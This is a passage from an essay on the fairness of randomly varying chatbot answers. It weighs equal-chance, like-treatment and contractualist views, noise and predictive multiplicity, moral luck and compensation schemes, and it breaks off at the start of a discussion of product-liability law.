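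Removing the randomness can mean that similar people no longer have similar chances. In *Metric-Fair Classifier Derandomization*, Wu, Chen and Liu (2022) examine a method that replaces the random draws with a fixed yes or no for each type of applicant, keeping the overall shares of yes and no about the same. If everyone had roughly a 50% chance before, two similar applicants of different types now get opposite answers about half the time. A simpler method draws one threshold and applies it to everyone. It keeps similar people's chances similar, but the overall result can vary much more. In System B, a single draw would have a 1% chance of harming all 100,000 users and a 99% chance of harming none, although each user's risk would still be 1%.

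Truong, Zimmermann and Heidari (2025), in *Toward Valid Measurement Of (Un)fairness For Generative AI*, extend the idea of equal chances to systems such as chatbots. They argue that people who are alike in the respects that morally justify different treatment should face the same distribution of harm and benefit, whatever their other characteristics. The two parents do face the same distribution. Truong and colleagues also define an unfair outcome as unequal treatment based on traits linked to social groups, so under their definition an injury that depends only on a random number isn't unfair.

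### Equal risks make the total less certain

Giving people equal risks has a side effect that Ralph Keeney identified in *Equity and Public Risk* (1980). Two people are enough to show it. Let their risks be p₁ and p₂, let each draw be independent, and keep p₁ + p₂ fixed, so that the expected number of injuries stays the same. The variance of that number, which measures how far it tends to stray from its average, is

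p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂) = (p₁ + p₂) − (p₁² + p₂²)

The first bracket is fixed. The sum of squares in the second is smallest when p₁ = p₂, so the variance is greatest when the risks are equal. With one expected injury, the possibilities look like this:

| Risks of the two people | Nobody hurt | One hurt | Both hurt | Variance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% and 0% | 0% | 100% | 0% | 0 |
| 80% and 20% | 16% | 68% | 16% | 0.32 |
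| 50% and 50% | 25% | 50% | 25% | 0.5 |

This causes trouble for anyone who wants to justify equal risks by the number of victims alone. Let h(k) be the badness of k injuries, with h(0) = 0. The expected badness is

(p₁ + p₂) · h(1) + p₁p₂ · [h(2) − 2h(1)]

Making the risks more equal increases p₁p₂, the chance that both children are injured. This can reduce the expected badness only if h(2) is less than 2h(1), so that a second injury matters less than the first. Someone averse to catastrophes thinks a second injury matters more, and under Harsanyi's theorem two equally serious injuries are exactly twice as bad as one. It seems wrong to discount the second child's injury just to account for fairness. A better solution is to value equal chances separately from the number of victims, as Keeney and Winkler did in *Evaluating Decision Strategies for Equity of Public Risks* (1985).

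Bernard, Rheinberger and Treich (2017) point out in *Catastrophe Aversion and Risk Equity in an Interdependent World* that the conflict also depends on the draws being independent. Diamond's coin toss gives both parents a 50% risk and always harms exactly one of them, so the chances are equal and the number harmed is certain. Gajdos and colleagues describe a sinking ship with four passengers and a lifeboat built for two. If the passengers draw lots for the seats, two die. If all four climb in, each still has a 50% risk of dying, but either everyone drowns or everyone lives.

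When a chatbot has many users, independent draws make little difference to the total. In System B, the total is rarely far from 1,000. Someone who worries about catastrophes has more reason to fear a common cause, such as a faulty update that spoils everyone's answers on the same day.

### What surveys show

In *Equity and Public Risk: Some Empirical Results* (1982), Hammerton and colleagues tested Keeney's argument with a survey. They compared the certain death of one person, not yet identified, in a population of N with an independent 1/N risk of death for each person. The second option might kill nobody, or several people. Keeney's argument implies that people who care about equal risks should prefer the second option, but a majority preferred the first, showing an aversion to catastrophe.

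This is weaker evidence against equal chances than it may appear. If everyone is equally likely to be the one certain victim, each person's risk is 1/N under both options, and only the total differs. Respondents could have chosen the certain death and still thought everyone should have the same chance of being the victim.

Unlike this one, most of the surveys that Rheinberger and Treich collected suggest that people accept the chance of a larger disaster. In a 1983 study, Baruch Fischhoff varied the possible losses and their probabilities, and at least 70% of participants chose the gamble in every case. But the wording can reverse such results. Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked about an outbreak expected to kill 600 people. When one programme was described as meaning that 400 people would die for certain, 78% preferred a gamble with a one-in-three chance that nobody would die. When the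 same programme was described as saving 200 people, 72% preferred it to the gamble.

Participants in such studies have to imagine themselves as planners and ignore what each option would cost. The questions are also about how many people die, with little or nothing about how the risk is shared, so participants who prefer the gamble may only be hoping to save everyone. This evidence doesn't establish whether the public would prefer A or B.

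### Whether safe answers are scarce

Broome's lotteries are for goods that can't go to everyone. If one patient gets the kidney, the other has to go without, but a chatbot that gives one parent the right dose can also give it to the other. Meeting both claims would be perfectly fair and better for the children. A lottery over whose child dies makes sense only if one of them has to die. The exception Jain and colleagues make for criminal trials supports the same conclusion, because a parent's claim to the correct dose, like a defendant's claim to a correct verdict, doesn't depend on what anyone else receives.

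The best reply is that the work of making answers safe is scarce, even if the answers are not. A developer can't test every question and fix every bad answer, so some users will still face risk. The developer is then in the same position as the government before the hurricane, and spreading the remaining risk evenly is fairer than leaving it all with people who have one rare illness.

I find no way to stretch this reply over all lottery harm, though.

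The view that an equal chance of harm is fair applies only to the risk that would remain after a reasonable amount of safety work. Unlike a government, which doesn't choose the storms it faces, a company chooses its safety budget, so it can't set that budget too low and then cite a lack of resources as an excuse. If one repair would make the answer safe for every parent, their equal risk is no reason to delay it.

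### A draw that users don't know about

Patients in a kidney lottery can learn the rules and check that the draw was honest. The two parents each see one answer and cannot tell from the screen that another was possible.

A defender of equal chances can say that ignorance doesn't change the odds. A coin tossed in secret still gives both sides 50%, and neither parent has an advantage, because neither knows about the risk. This is a good answer to the charge that one parent was treated worse than the other, but it doesn't excuse the developer for not telling them. A parent who knew about a 1% risk could check the packet or call a pharmacist. Users who were told might still dislike the arrangement. Saunders notes that a lottery for school places in Brighton and Hove, in England, led to considerable public outcry. Telling users about the risk also leaves open whether they have consented to it.

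### Asking twice

A parent who knows that a chatbot's answers vary might send the question twice and call a pharmacist if the doses differ. If the answers are independent, this parent is misled only when both give the same wrong dose, which has a probability of at most 0.01 × 0.01, or 1 in 10,000, compared with 1 in 100 for a parent who asks once. Saunders contrasts random draws with contests of skill as ways of settling competing claims. Here the outcome depends partly on skill, which favours people who know how chatbots work.

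One can reply that every message still has the same odds, and that patients who seek a second opinion also do better than those who don't. The randomness even helps the careful parent, because System A would repeat its dangerous answer and the parent might take the repetition as confirmation.

But the two parents no longer have an equal chance of harm, which was the reason for calling the draw fair. By the standard of Truong and colleagues, the difference is acceptable only if knowing to ask twice morally justifies one family facing a hundredth of the other's risk. That seems hard to defend, since the child who takes the medicine has no say in how many times the parent asks. A developer could narrow the gap by having the system compare several answers before showing one to any user.

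## The view that the same question should get the same answer

Perhaps the two parents should have had the same answer, not just the same odds of a correct one. They asked the same question, for children who needed the same dose. If like cases should be treated alike, the developer did something wrong by giving one parent the right dose and the other a dangerous one, even though their chances were equal beforehand.

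The argument depends on what the developer could tell the parent who got the wrong answer. A hospital that treats the sicker of two patients first can explain the order to the one who waits, and a hospital that draws lots for a kidney can explain that it had only one. The developer can only say that the random number came out differently, which identifies the cause of the difference but gives the parent no reason to accept it. Nothing about the children called for different answers, and right answers were not scarce, so both parents could have had one.

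Lawyers have run into a milder version of the problem, in which programs treat two people very differently because of a slight difference between them. The two parents don't differ even slightly. Such treatment seems unfair, and that feeling already influences how regulators approach employment and lending, but Bambauer, Mayer and Zarsky (2022), in *When a Small Change Makes a Big Difference*, found no settled account of what is wrong with it.

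By this standard, System B is worse than System A, because two people who ask B the same question have about a 2% chance of getting one harmful answer and one safe one.

### Noise in human judgement

The psychologist Daniel Kahneman, the management professor Olivier Sibony and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein made the best-known case against such variation in their book *Noise* (2021). By "noise" they mean unwanted variation in judgements of the same problem. Some noise comes from differences between people. One judge may be stricter than another overall, or strict about drug offences and lenient about theft, so a sentence depends on who hears the case. *Occasion noise* is variation within one person, who may decide the same case differently when tired or in a bad mood. Kahneman told UBS that the hour of a doctor's appointment is "a sort of lottery" for the patient, because the doctor's state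 changes during the day.

A chatbot's random draw resembles occasion noise, because everyone who uses the same model with the same settings has, in effect, the same judge at different moments.

strategy+business' *How noisy is your company* describes a study of noise, or variation between employees' decisions on identical cases, at an insurance company. The median difference between underwriters' prices for the same policy was 55%, and the median difference between claims adjusters' payouts for the same claim was 43%. Quotes of $8,000 and $14,000, for example, differ by about 55% of their average. When asked how much variation they expected in expert judgements, 828 senior executives in various industries gave a median answer of 10%.

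Judges also vary a lot. In a 1981 study described by UChicago News, about 200 judges considered the same 16 hypothetical cases, and all agreed on a prison term in only three. Next Big Idea Club's summary of the book *Noise* reports an average sentence of seven years and a gap of 3.5 years between two randomly chosen judges. All these figures compare different people, so they are little evidence of how much one person varies from day to day. The book's tentative estimate is that this day-to-day variation, called occasion noise, is usually a small share of the total noise.

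*Governing by Algorithm* (Sunstein, 2022) argues that algorithms eliminate noise, which prevents unequal treatment and reduces errors. *Using Algorithms in Governance* (Sunstein, 2023) adds that they "give the same answer every time". That is true of a fixed formula for scoring loan applications, but a chatbot's answers can vary even at temperature zero.

There are also cases where consistency doesn't reduce errors. In *When noise mitigates bias in human–algorithm decision-making*, Poodiack Parsons and Torenvlied (2025) simulated people who take advice from algorithms and found that noise-free advice is not generally desirable. But the complaint about unequal treatment doesn't depend on the number of errors, so it would apply to the two parents even if a consistent chatbot harmed just as many children.

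### When equally accurate models disagree

Computer scientists have studied a related problem called *predictive multiplicity*, in which models that are about equally accurate overall make different predictions about the same person. In *Arbitrariness Lies Beyond the Fairness-Accuracy Frontier*, Long, Hsu and colleagues (2023) trained many versions of a program that predicts how students will perform, changing only the random seed, a number that determines the random steps in training. At first the versions mostly agreed about each student. The researchers then applied a standard correction that makes error rates more similar across groups of students. Accuracy fell only slightly, but for 20% of the students the prediction came to depend on the seed, making it comparable to a coin flip.

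Average figures can hide this completely. Suppose each of m models is wrong about a share ε of people, and each is wrong about different people. Long and colleagues prove that the share of people about whom some of the models disagree can then be as high as

min(100%, m · ε)

even if every model is equally accurate for every group. With an error rate of 5%, 20 models are enough to make everybody's result depend on which one the developer happens to choose.

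Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues (2024), in *The Cost of Arbitrariness for Individuals*, describe what a job applicant loses when this happens. An applicant whom some models accept and others reject can't tell which applications deserve the most effort, while applicants who get consistent results can see a pattern and plan around it. A rejected applicant who follows advice on how to improve may find that the change no longer helps under the next version of the model. The employer also has no good reason to prefer one model to another, yet its choice favours some applicants over others who are much like them.

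### A fresh draw and a fixed choice

A random seed is used once, during training, whereas a chatbot draws at random again for every query. Some students' predictions are as likely to go one way as the other, depending on the seed. Once the school has installed one version of the program, such a student gets the same prediction every time, and so does anyone else with the same record. The installed program therefore treats like cases alike, but the student's prediction is still arbitrary because the school could just as well have installed a version that gives the opposite answer.

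If the program drew a new prediction each time, with a 50% chance of a good result, a student who tried five times would have about a 97% chance (1 − 0.5⁵) of getting at least one. But two students with identical records could get opposite predictions.

The losses that Ganesh, Daldaban and colleagues describe therefore change when the system draws a new answer each time. A person can plan around an arbitrary but fixed answer, at least until the next update, but yesterday's answer is a poor guide to today's if each is drawn afresh. Fresh draws do make it easier to get a better answer, since the person can ask again, though the parent who has read a dangerous dose has no reason to.

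The like-treatment view is awkward here because it counts against the fresh draw but not the installed program, even though the student who fails because of a seed gets no better explanation than the parent who was unlucky.

### Settings that users never see

Providers make further choices when they run a finished model. In *Beyond Model Weights* (2026), Saito, Oba and colleagues examined these choices in diffusion language models, which start with a row of blanks and fill them in over many steps instead of writing from left to right. The provider decides how many tokens to fill at each step, how long a stretch of text to work on at a time, and in what order to fill the blanks. Saito and colleagues tried four, three and two options for these settings respectively, for a total of 24 combinations.

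They put 10,000 questions to each of three models under every combination. One question describes a grandson and his grandfather trying to book an Uber and asks who was not comfortable using the phone. The text doesn't settle it, so the correct answer is that nobody can tell. Half of the questions were of this ambiguous kind, and for these the measure of bias was

(stereotyped answers − opposite answers) / all answers

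The model LLaDA-8B's score ranged from 0.095 to 0.153 depending on the settings, which is about 10 to 15 extra stereotyped answers per 100. The settings also changed which of the three models was the least biased. Further training on the correct answers lowered LLaDA-8B's score at its default settings from about 0.12 to 0.015, but the score still ranged from 0.006 to 0.169 across all 24 combinations of settings.

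Most of this spread comes from the faster settings. Before the extra training, LLaDA-8B scored between 0.121 and 0.126 when it filled one token per step, whatever the other settings were. When it filled two or more, between 5% and 33% of its replies had no readable final answer, and the scores leave those replies out. The highest score after training, 0.169, comes from settings at which 41% of replies had no readable final answer.

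The experiment also compares settings rather than random draws. LLaDA-8B ran at temperature zero, so the result is closer to predictive multiplicity than to lottery harm. It would matter for like treatment if a provider switched to faster settings when its servers were busy, because people who asked in the evening might then get more biased answers than people who asked the same question in the morning.

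### Creel and Hellman's case against the principle

The philosopher Kathleen Creel, who later co-wrote the case for lotteries in hiring with Jain and Wilson, doubts that arbitrariness is a wrong at all. In *The Algorithmic Leviathan* (2022), she and the legal scholar Deborah Hellman ask what rejected applicants for jobs and loans mean when they call a decision arbitrary. The wrong may be a broken promise if a lender ignored its announced criteria, and it is discrimination if the lender rejected people because of their race. Otherwise, the complaint is that the lender's program picks borrowers badly by the lender's own standards. That complaint assumes the lender owes it to borrowers to pursue its own profit efficiently, and Creel and Hellman see no reason to think it does.

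They treat the principle of like treatment in the same way. Following the legal scholar Peter Westen, they point out that people are alike only with respect to some purpose. If a program hires one of two equally good widget makers and rejects the other, it is worse at finding widget makers than it could be. That is bad for the employer and frustrates the rejected worker, but in their view it doesn't wrong the worker.

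Their view changes when many employers rely on the same program. More than a third of Fortune 100 companies used the same screening tool, HireVue. A qualified person whom one flawed program rejects can apply elsewhere. But if most employers use that program, or different programs trained on the same data, the person may be shut out of a whole field of work. Excluding someone so widely needs a justification, and an arbitrary rule isn't one.

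Creel and Hellman's remedy is more randomness. Two equally accurate models might each always reject a well-qualified applicant, one rejecting Juan and the other Alice. Creel and Hellman would have the software choose between the models at random for each decision, so that neither applicant is rejected everywhere. Each application would then depend on the kind of random draw that the like-treatment view condemns.

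System A may be worse than B on this test, because B excludes nobody. Asking A again doesn't help someone with the rare illness, and other chatbots that learned from similar data may fail on the same question. How much worse A is depends on what other help the person has. A patient with a good specialist loses less than one who has only chatbots.

The argument is less convincing as a defence of giving the two parents different answers by chance. A lender may choose its customers badly without wronging anyone, but the parent isn't competing to be chosen, and the question about the dose has a correct answer. A company that offers its chatbot for health questions invites parents to rely on it, and Creel and Hellman accept that inviting reliance can create a duty. They could still reply that the company would then wrong the parent by failing to give a safe answer, whether or not the other parent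 received one.

### Levelling down

The developer could treat the two parents alike by giving both the dangerous dose. Philosophers raise this "levelling-down objection" against equality in general, because making the better-off person worse off can remove an inequality but helps nobody.

Consistency can be badly misleading. If a question has a query risk of p, the chance that one of two users gets a harmful answer and the other a safe one is 2p(1 − p).

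| Query risk | Chance that two users' answers differ in safety |
|---|---|
| 0% | 0% |
| 1% | 2% |
| 50% | 50% |
| 99% | 2% |
| 100% | 0% |

A chatbot that harms 99% of the people who ask the same question is as consistent as one that harms 1%. A developer who cared only about consistency would have a reason to raise a 60% risk of harm to 100%.

A defender can say that treating people alike is one value among several, so harming both children is fairer in one respect but far worse overall. Broome's account has a similar result, since it counts giving the kidney to neither patient as perfectly fair. But this reply implies that harming the second child would be good in some way, and it is hard to see how, since the first parent gains nothing from it. The first parent's complaint is more likely to be that the chatbot could give the right dose and didn't. If so, the other parent's safe answer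 matters because it proves that the chatbot could give the right dose.

### Questions with many good answers

Identical answers are often not desirable. Kahneman himself, as The Conversation reports, calls noise variability "where you don't want it". Courts and insurers should be consistent, but people who ask a chatbot to name their bakery would not all want the same name. *Systemizing Multiplicity* (Ganesh, Taïk and Farnadi, 2025), a review of 80 papers, likewise concludes that disagreement between models can be harmful in medicine or law but is "not inherently bad", and that deliberate randomness can help when outcomes become too uniform.

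It is harder to apply this view to moral and political disputes, because a chatbot that always takes the same side spreads one company's view to everyone who asks. If it picks a side at random, each user sees one view and may not realise that someone else got the opposite one. Setting out the main positions avoids both problems, and it also works for medical questions on which doctors disagree. The wording and layout can still vary from user to user. If one parent gets the right dose in a table and another gets it in a paragraph, neither is worse off.

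### When a safe answer is known

These objections don't defeat the narrower claim that when a safe answer is known and the system can give it, the developer has a duty to provide it to everyone who asks. For example, the packet states the dose of a common fever medicine, and a chatbot that gets the dose right 99 times in 100 is clearly capable of giving it. Giving every parent the same wrong dose would not meet this duty, even though the answers would be consistent.

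A model that gets an answer right 99% of the time can't necessarily get it right every time, as a developer might point out. But the developer can also add a check on the dose or write a fixed reply to a common question. The system's abilities therefore depend partly on what the developer will pay for, and a fixed reply about a widely used medicine costs little compared with checking every possible question.

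The claim counts against System A as well as System B. A's model may have no safe advice about the rare illness, but the developer can make it refer people to a specialist, which is safe even when the model can't produce a useful answer. But referring everyone to a professional on every question would be a poor way to meet the duty, because a parent with a feverish child at three in the morning needs to know what dose to give.

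## The view that each injured user has a claim of their own

A developer that owes every user a safe answer owes it to each of them separately. If one parent reads the dangerous dose, the developer cannot defend itself by pointing to the 99 other parents who read the right one, because those answers helped other people's children. The 1% failure rate describes the users as a group, but the harm falls entirely on one child.

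The complaint would stand even if both parents had read the dangerous dose, and small gains to many other people don't cancel it. Rüger (2018), in *On Ex Ante Contractualism*, quotes C. S. Lewis on two people with toothache sitting side by side. Nobody feels their combined pain, even if the room can be said to contain twice as much. Similarly, if 99,000 users each save a few minutes, none of them gains anything comparable to what the injured child has lost.

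### One complaint at a time

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon's moral theory, contractualism, is based on the idea that we should be able to justify our actions to each person they affect. Under this theory, an action is wrong if it breaks any set of general principles "that no one could reasonably reject". Endörfer (2025), in *Contractualism and Compensation for Risk Impositions*, explains two restrictions on reasonable objections. People may object only on behalf of a single person in a given position, so they can't combine many small complaints into a large one. They also can't reject a principle for burdening them if every alternative would burden someone else much more.

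In Endörfer's example, the death of one man, Bob, would spare ten million people slight discomfort. Anyone who adds up harms has to ask whether ten million is enough to justify his death. Under Scanlon's test the number doesn't matter, because Bob's complaint is stronger than any one of theirs.

In *Contractualism and Intuitionism*, Scanlon (2025) still finds the idea of justifying actions to others appealing, but now thinks that developing a specific moral theory from it may well have been a mistake.

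### Weighing a complaint about a risk

Bob's case is easy because we know what will happen to each person. A developer knows only the risks, and contractualists disagree about how much weight to give a complaint about a risk. *Ex ante* contractualists discount the complaint by the probability of the harm, so a 1% risk of losing $500 counts as a loss of $5. *Ex post* contractualists count the full $500 if they can foresee that somebody will lose it, even if they can't yet say who.

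In *Contractualism and social risk* (2015), the philosopher Johann Frick defends discounting. In a case that Rüger retells, a virus will kill a million children unless they get a vaccine. One vaccine saves them all but leaves each child with a paralysed leg. Another gives each child a 99.9% chance of full health and a 0.1% chance of death.

Frick considers one child at a time. Rüger supposes that full health is worth 10 to a child called Ann, life with a paralysed leg 8, and death 0. The first vaccine is then worth 8 to her, and the second, which gives her a 0.999 chance of full health, is worth 0.999 × 10 = 9.99. Anyone who cared only about Ann would choose the second, and the same is true of every other child. An *ex post* contractualist would choose the first, because about 1,000 children will die from the second, and each of them loses far more than the use of a leg. Scanlon originally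 took the *ex post* view but, as Rüger notes, later changed his position and credited Frick.

The same disagreement arises over System B, with its 1% risk for all 100,000 users. Suppose a safe answer is worth $10 to a user and a harmful one does $500 of damage, such as the cost of a hospital visit after which the child recovers fully. Before the draw, each user can expect to gain

0.99 × $10 − 0.01 × $500 = $4.90

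Discounted complaints therefore give no reason to withdraw the chatbot. But about 1,000 people will lose $500 each, whereas withdrawing it would cost nobody more than $10. If complaints count in full, the developer has to withdraw it, at least when the injured get no compensation.

System A offers the same total gain of $490,000, but *ex ante* contractualism rejects it because the 1,000 people who ask its one bad question can each expect to lose $500, with no discount for uncertainty. This answers part of a challenge in James (2012), *Contractualism's (Not So) Slippery Slope*, to explain how a fully *ex ante* version would differ from ordinary cost-benefit analysis. The two agree on System B, where all users are alike, but differ on System A because under *ex ante* contractualism the gains to 99,000 people can't make up for one person's certain loss.

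James objects that the *ex post* version makes most public policy hard to justify. Fried (2015), in *Can Contractualism Save Us From Aggregation?*, goes further and argues that contractualist principles that really avoid adding up harms would forbid all action if they applied to everyday risks.

Endörfer replies that tiny risks don't count until someone's injury is foreseeable, which happens when each of *n* people faces a risk of roughly 1/*n*. Endörfer equates this with near certainty that somebody gets hurt, but if the risks are independent, the chance is about 63%. For a 95% chance, each person's risk must be about 3/*n*, which is 3 in 100,000 for 100,000 users and 3 in 100 million for 100 million users. A popular chatbot would therefore have to be far safer than an obscure one, although a parent may face the same risk from using either.

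### Whoever it proves to be

*Decide as You Would with Full Information!* (Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve, 2012) gives a different argument for looking beyond each person's chances. Two children, Adam and Bill, are about to go blind, and Teresa, a stranger, can give them one of two medicines. The first would leave both with considerably impaired sight, worth 0.8 to each. The second would give one child perfect sight, worth 1, and leave the other with severely impaired sight, worth 0.65, and each child is equally likely to be the one with perfect sight. The second medicine is worth 0.825 on average to each child, so it looks better for both.

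Teresa thinks, however, that helping the worse-off child matters more than a slightly larger total. If she knew which child would be the unlucky one, she would choose the equal medicine, whether it was Bill or Adam. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve conclude that she should choose it now, because she would make the same choice whatever the missing information turned out to be.

For a chatbot, the missing information is which users will get harmful answers. A developer that would cancel the launch if it knew who those users were, whoever they turned out to be, shouldn't go ahead just because it doesn't know.

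But this argument doesn't settle the case of System B. Teresa gives extra weight to the worse off but doesn't let every gain to them outweigh every loss to others, so she might still launch a chatbot that brings $990,000 of benefits and $500,000 of damage. The principle also applies only when the ranking is the same in every possible outcome. With independent draws, there is a chance of less than 1 in 10⁴³⁶ that nobody gets hurt, and in that case launching is better. Read strictly, the principle therefore doesn't apply to B, but it would apply if a lottery always picked exactly 1,000 victims. It would be odd if so much depended on that difference. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve also point out that nobody in their examples imposes a harm. Teresa is treating children who are already losing their sight, whereas a wrong dose from a chatbot can injure a child who would otherwise have recovered.

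The phrase "whoever it proves to be" raises a further problem, because a person's risk can depend on how we describe them. "The parent at number 12" has a 1% risk and "the first parent to read a wrong dose" has a 100% risk, yet both descriptions may refer to the same parent. Mahtani (2017), in *The ex ante pareto principle*, argues that comparing people's prospects can give inconsistent results unless we limit which descriptions count. Anyone who discounts the parent's complaint to 1% has to explain why the first description is the right one.

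### What discounting allows

Rüger's main objection to Frick is a case with 26 hostages in separate glass boxes. A villain will either shoot at the one box made of ordinary glass, killing the person inside, or at the 25 boxes made of thick glass, which would crack and leave each occupant slightly disfigured for life. If everyone can see who is in the weak box, a contractualist spares that person. If the boxes are opaque and nobody knows who is where, each hostage has only a 1 in 26 chance of being in the weak box. On a scale where death is 0, disfigurement 9.5 and full health 10, shooting at the weak box gives each hostage an expected value of 9.62, and shooting at the other 25 gives each 9.52. *Ex ante* contractualism now lets the villain kill someone to spare 25 people a minor injury, although the only difference is that nobody knows who is in the weak box.

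Similarly, if neither the developer nor anyone else has tested System A, nobody knows which question it fails on, and each user has a 1% risk as far as anyone can tell. A complaint that would have been worth $500 is then worth $5 because the developer didn't test the system. Frick accounts for this by applying the discount only when finding out would cost more than anyone could reasonably be expected to spend. This restriction matters a great deal for chatbots, since it costs little to send a common question many times and read the replies.

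Discounting can also permit a large number of injuries. One version of a chatbot might be certain to injure one named user and no one else, while another gives each of 100,000 users, including that one, a 40% risk of the same injury. The named user's risk is 60 percentage points higher with the first version, and everyone else's is 40 points higher with the second. If complaints are compared one at a time, the named user's is the strongest, so the developer should choose the second version, which would injure about 40,000 people.

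Frick admits that the theory goes too far in such cases. In one, rescuing a trapped miner uses up money that would otherwise have made the mine safer for 1,000 others and saved about 20 lives. Frick would let the loss of life override the stronger individual complaint. Rüger answers that *ex post* contractualists could make the same exception when their own theory is too strict.

### Whether every user really gains

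The most natural defence of a chatbot that sometimes fails is that it leaves every user better off on balance. James compares this to letting ambulances ignore traffic rules, which makes the roads slightly more dangerous for everyone but gives each person faster help in an emergency.

If a safe answer brings a benefit *b* and a harmful one does damage *h*, a user gains on average only if

p(x) < b / (b + h)

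With a benefit of $10 and damage of $500, the risk must be below about 2%, so System B passes. But the benefit depends on what the user would otherwise have done. For a parent who has the medicine packet in the next room, a safe answer may save a minute, worth $1. The limit is then 0.2%, and this parent loses about $4 on average by asking. The average gain to other users doesn't justify the service to this parent.

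If users knew about the risk, only people who expected to gain would use the chatbot, and the claim that every user gains would be much closer to the truth. Otherwise the developer is deciding for the users, and can't defend the decision just by saying that they chose to ask. Fleurbaey and Voorhoeve doubt that following people's poorly informed preferences promotes their autonomy at all.

The defence also fails if the developer left out a cheap precaution. Endörfer cites the philosopher Yunmeng Cai, who argues that people can reasonably reject a risky practice if a similar benefit was available at lower risk. Suppose an automatic dose check costs the user 50 cents per answer and cuts the risk from 1% to 0.1%. The average gain rises from $4.90 to $8.99. The injured parent can therefore reasonably object that the check was missing, even though every user could expect to gain without it.

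Some people who bear the risk may never use the chatbot, such as a patient whose nurse relied on it. Endörfer discusses a comparable case in which Jeb, an Amish farmer who never flies, loses an arm to debris from a passing plane. The risk cannot be justified to Jeb by saying that every user gains, because he is not a user. *Ex ante* contractualism still permits the flights, because his risk was one in a million and passengers would lose a great deal without them.

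The case for a chatbot is stronger when the alternative is also dangerous. If 1,500 of the 100,000 parents would have given a dangerous dose by guessing, and only 1,000 do so with the chatbot, withdrawing it would leave 500 more children hurt. The strongest complaints on the two sides are then equally serious, and Endörfer thinks *ex post* contractualists can side with the larger group in such cases. Not all contractualists accept this step.

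### The same conduct, different results

Even if the chatbot is justified, the company may owe something to the parent who got the wrong dose. But if the company was careless, it was equally careless towards both parents, so it is hard to see why one child's injury should make it more blameworthy. The philosophers Bernard Williams and Thomas Nagel called this problem "moral luck": people's responsibility seems to depend on results they don't control.

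The problem is familiar from accident law. Two drivers may each look away from the road for a second, but only the one who hits a cyclist owes damages, which may run to millions. In *Moments of Carelessness and Massive Loss*, the legal philosopher Jeremy Waldron (1995) asks whether anyone can defend such liability as fair. Insurance reduces what the unlucky driver has to pay, but it doesn't explain why that driver should owe so much more than the other for the same inattention.

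In *The Punishment That Leaves Something to Chance*, the philosopher David Lewis imagines two would-be murderers, Dee and Dum, who fire at their enemies with equal malice. Dee hits and is put to death for murder, while Dum misses and gets a short prison sentence. Lewis finds nothing in what they wanted, what they did or how dangerous they are that justifies the different punishments. He then considers an open lottery as a punishment. A criminal who exposed a victim to an 80% risk of death would draw from eight short straws and two long ones, and be put to death if the straw was short. Lewis argues that present practice amounts to the same lottery, except that the punishment depends on whether the victim dies instead of on a straw.

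Lewis stages an argument between two voices about whether such a lottery is just. One says that equal odds are equal treatment, since chance alone makes the outcomes unequal. The other replies that those who hand people over to chance are "Fortune's accomplices". Lewis thinks the first is winning the argument but suspects that the second is right, and leaves the question open.

A chatbot company that pays only for actual injuries is in a lottery like this too, but luck matters very little to it because of its size. The number of people System B injures varies little, so at $500 each the company will usually pay between $470,000 and $530,000. Luck matters a lot to a clinic that runs the same model for 100 patients, because it has a 37% chance of paying nothing and a 26% chance of paying for two or more injuries. Luck matters just as much to the injured parent whether the company or the clinic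 runs the model.

That parent can have a claim even if the company is no more blameworthy than it would have been had the child stayed well. Waldron notes that compensating victims is central to accident law but at best secondary in criminal law. A company can owe one parent $500 and the other nothing because only one has a loss to repair.

### Three ways to pay

One remedy is to compensate only the people who were hurt. Another is to charge the company for the risk it creates, whether or not that risk leads to an injury. A common fund, to which all providers contribute, could also pay the victims. For System B, with the charge paid directly to users, the amounts would be:

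| Remedy | Cost to the company | Injured user receives | Unharmed user receives |
|---|---|---|---|
| Compensation for injury | About $500,000, depending on the draw | $500 | Nothing |
| Payment for risk | $500,000 | $5 | $5 |
| Common fund | Depends on how the fund sets contributions | $500 | Nothing |

Paying everyone for the risk means that what the company owes no longer depends on luck, but it leaves the injured parent with only $5 towards a loss of $500. Endörfer makes the same objection in Jeb's case. Giving Jeb 50 cents for his one-in-a-million risk has the same expected value as giving him $500,000 if he is hurt, so *ex ante* contractualism gives no reason to prefer the larger payment after an injury. Endörfer calls it callous to tell a man who has lost his arm that the 50 cents settled the matter.

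*Ex ante* contractualists could reply that people who dislike risk would prefer the promise of $500,000. But a slightly larger payment in advance might persuade them to give it up, and Jeb would still be left with almost nothing. According to Endörfer, a general duty to help people in need doesn't solve the problem either. A duty limited to emergency care would still leave Jeb badly off. If the duty compensated him for his whole loss, the *ex post* view would permit the flights too, and discounting would lose its main advantage.

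Compensation makes *ex post* contractualism much less strict. Once each injured user of System B receives more than $490, the uncompensated loss is below the $10 that others would lose without the chatbot, and the developer no longer has to withdraw it. The payments average only $5 per user. Compensation can't solve the problem if a child dies, because no payment can make up for that. It also doesn't excuse recklessness. Endörfer describes someone who loads five bullets into a six-chamber gun, fires once at a stranger's legs and then pays in full for any injury, which is plainly wrong. A similar objection applies to a company that skips a cheap dose check because settling claims costs less.

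A common fund protects victims when a small provider goes bankrupt, but it can weaken providers' incentive to improve safety. Suppose two providers each have 100,000 users, one with a 1% risk and the other with a 0.1% risk. They cause about $500,000 and $50,000 of damage. If they share the cost equally, each pays $275,000. The riskier provider could prevent $250,000 of damage by halving its risk, but it would save only $125,000 in contributions.

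Setting each company's contribution by its risk avoids this problem and keeps luck from affecting what the company pays, while victims still receive full compensation. But someone has to measure the risks, and injured users have to realise they have a claim. If only 200 of System B's 1,000 victims come forward, a company that compensates claimants pays $100,000. A fund that charged for the full risk would collect $500,000 and, after paying them, have $400,000 left to look for the other 800.

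## How liability law treats a harmful answer that most users never see

The injured parent can collect compensation only if the law holds somebody liable for the wrong dose. In most accident cases the victim has to prove negligence, which is a failure to take reasonable care. But under a rule called strict liability, American courts also let people injured by certain defective products recover from the maker even if it took all possible care. Whether strict liability covers an answer that only one user in a hundred sees depends on what kind of defect the answer is.

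### Three kinds of defect

The American Law Institute, a body of judges, lawyers and professors, summarises American accident law in books called Restatements. They don't bind any court, but many courts follow them. The Third Restatement's 1998 volume on product liability divides defects into three kinds.

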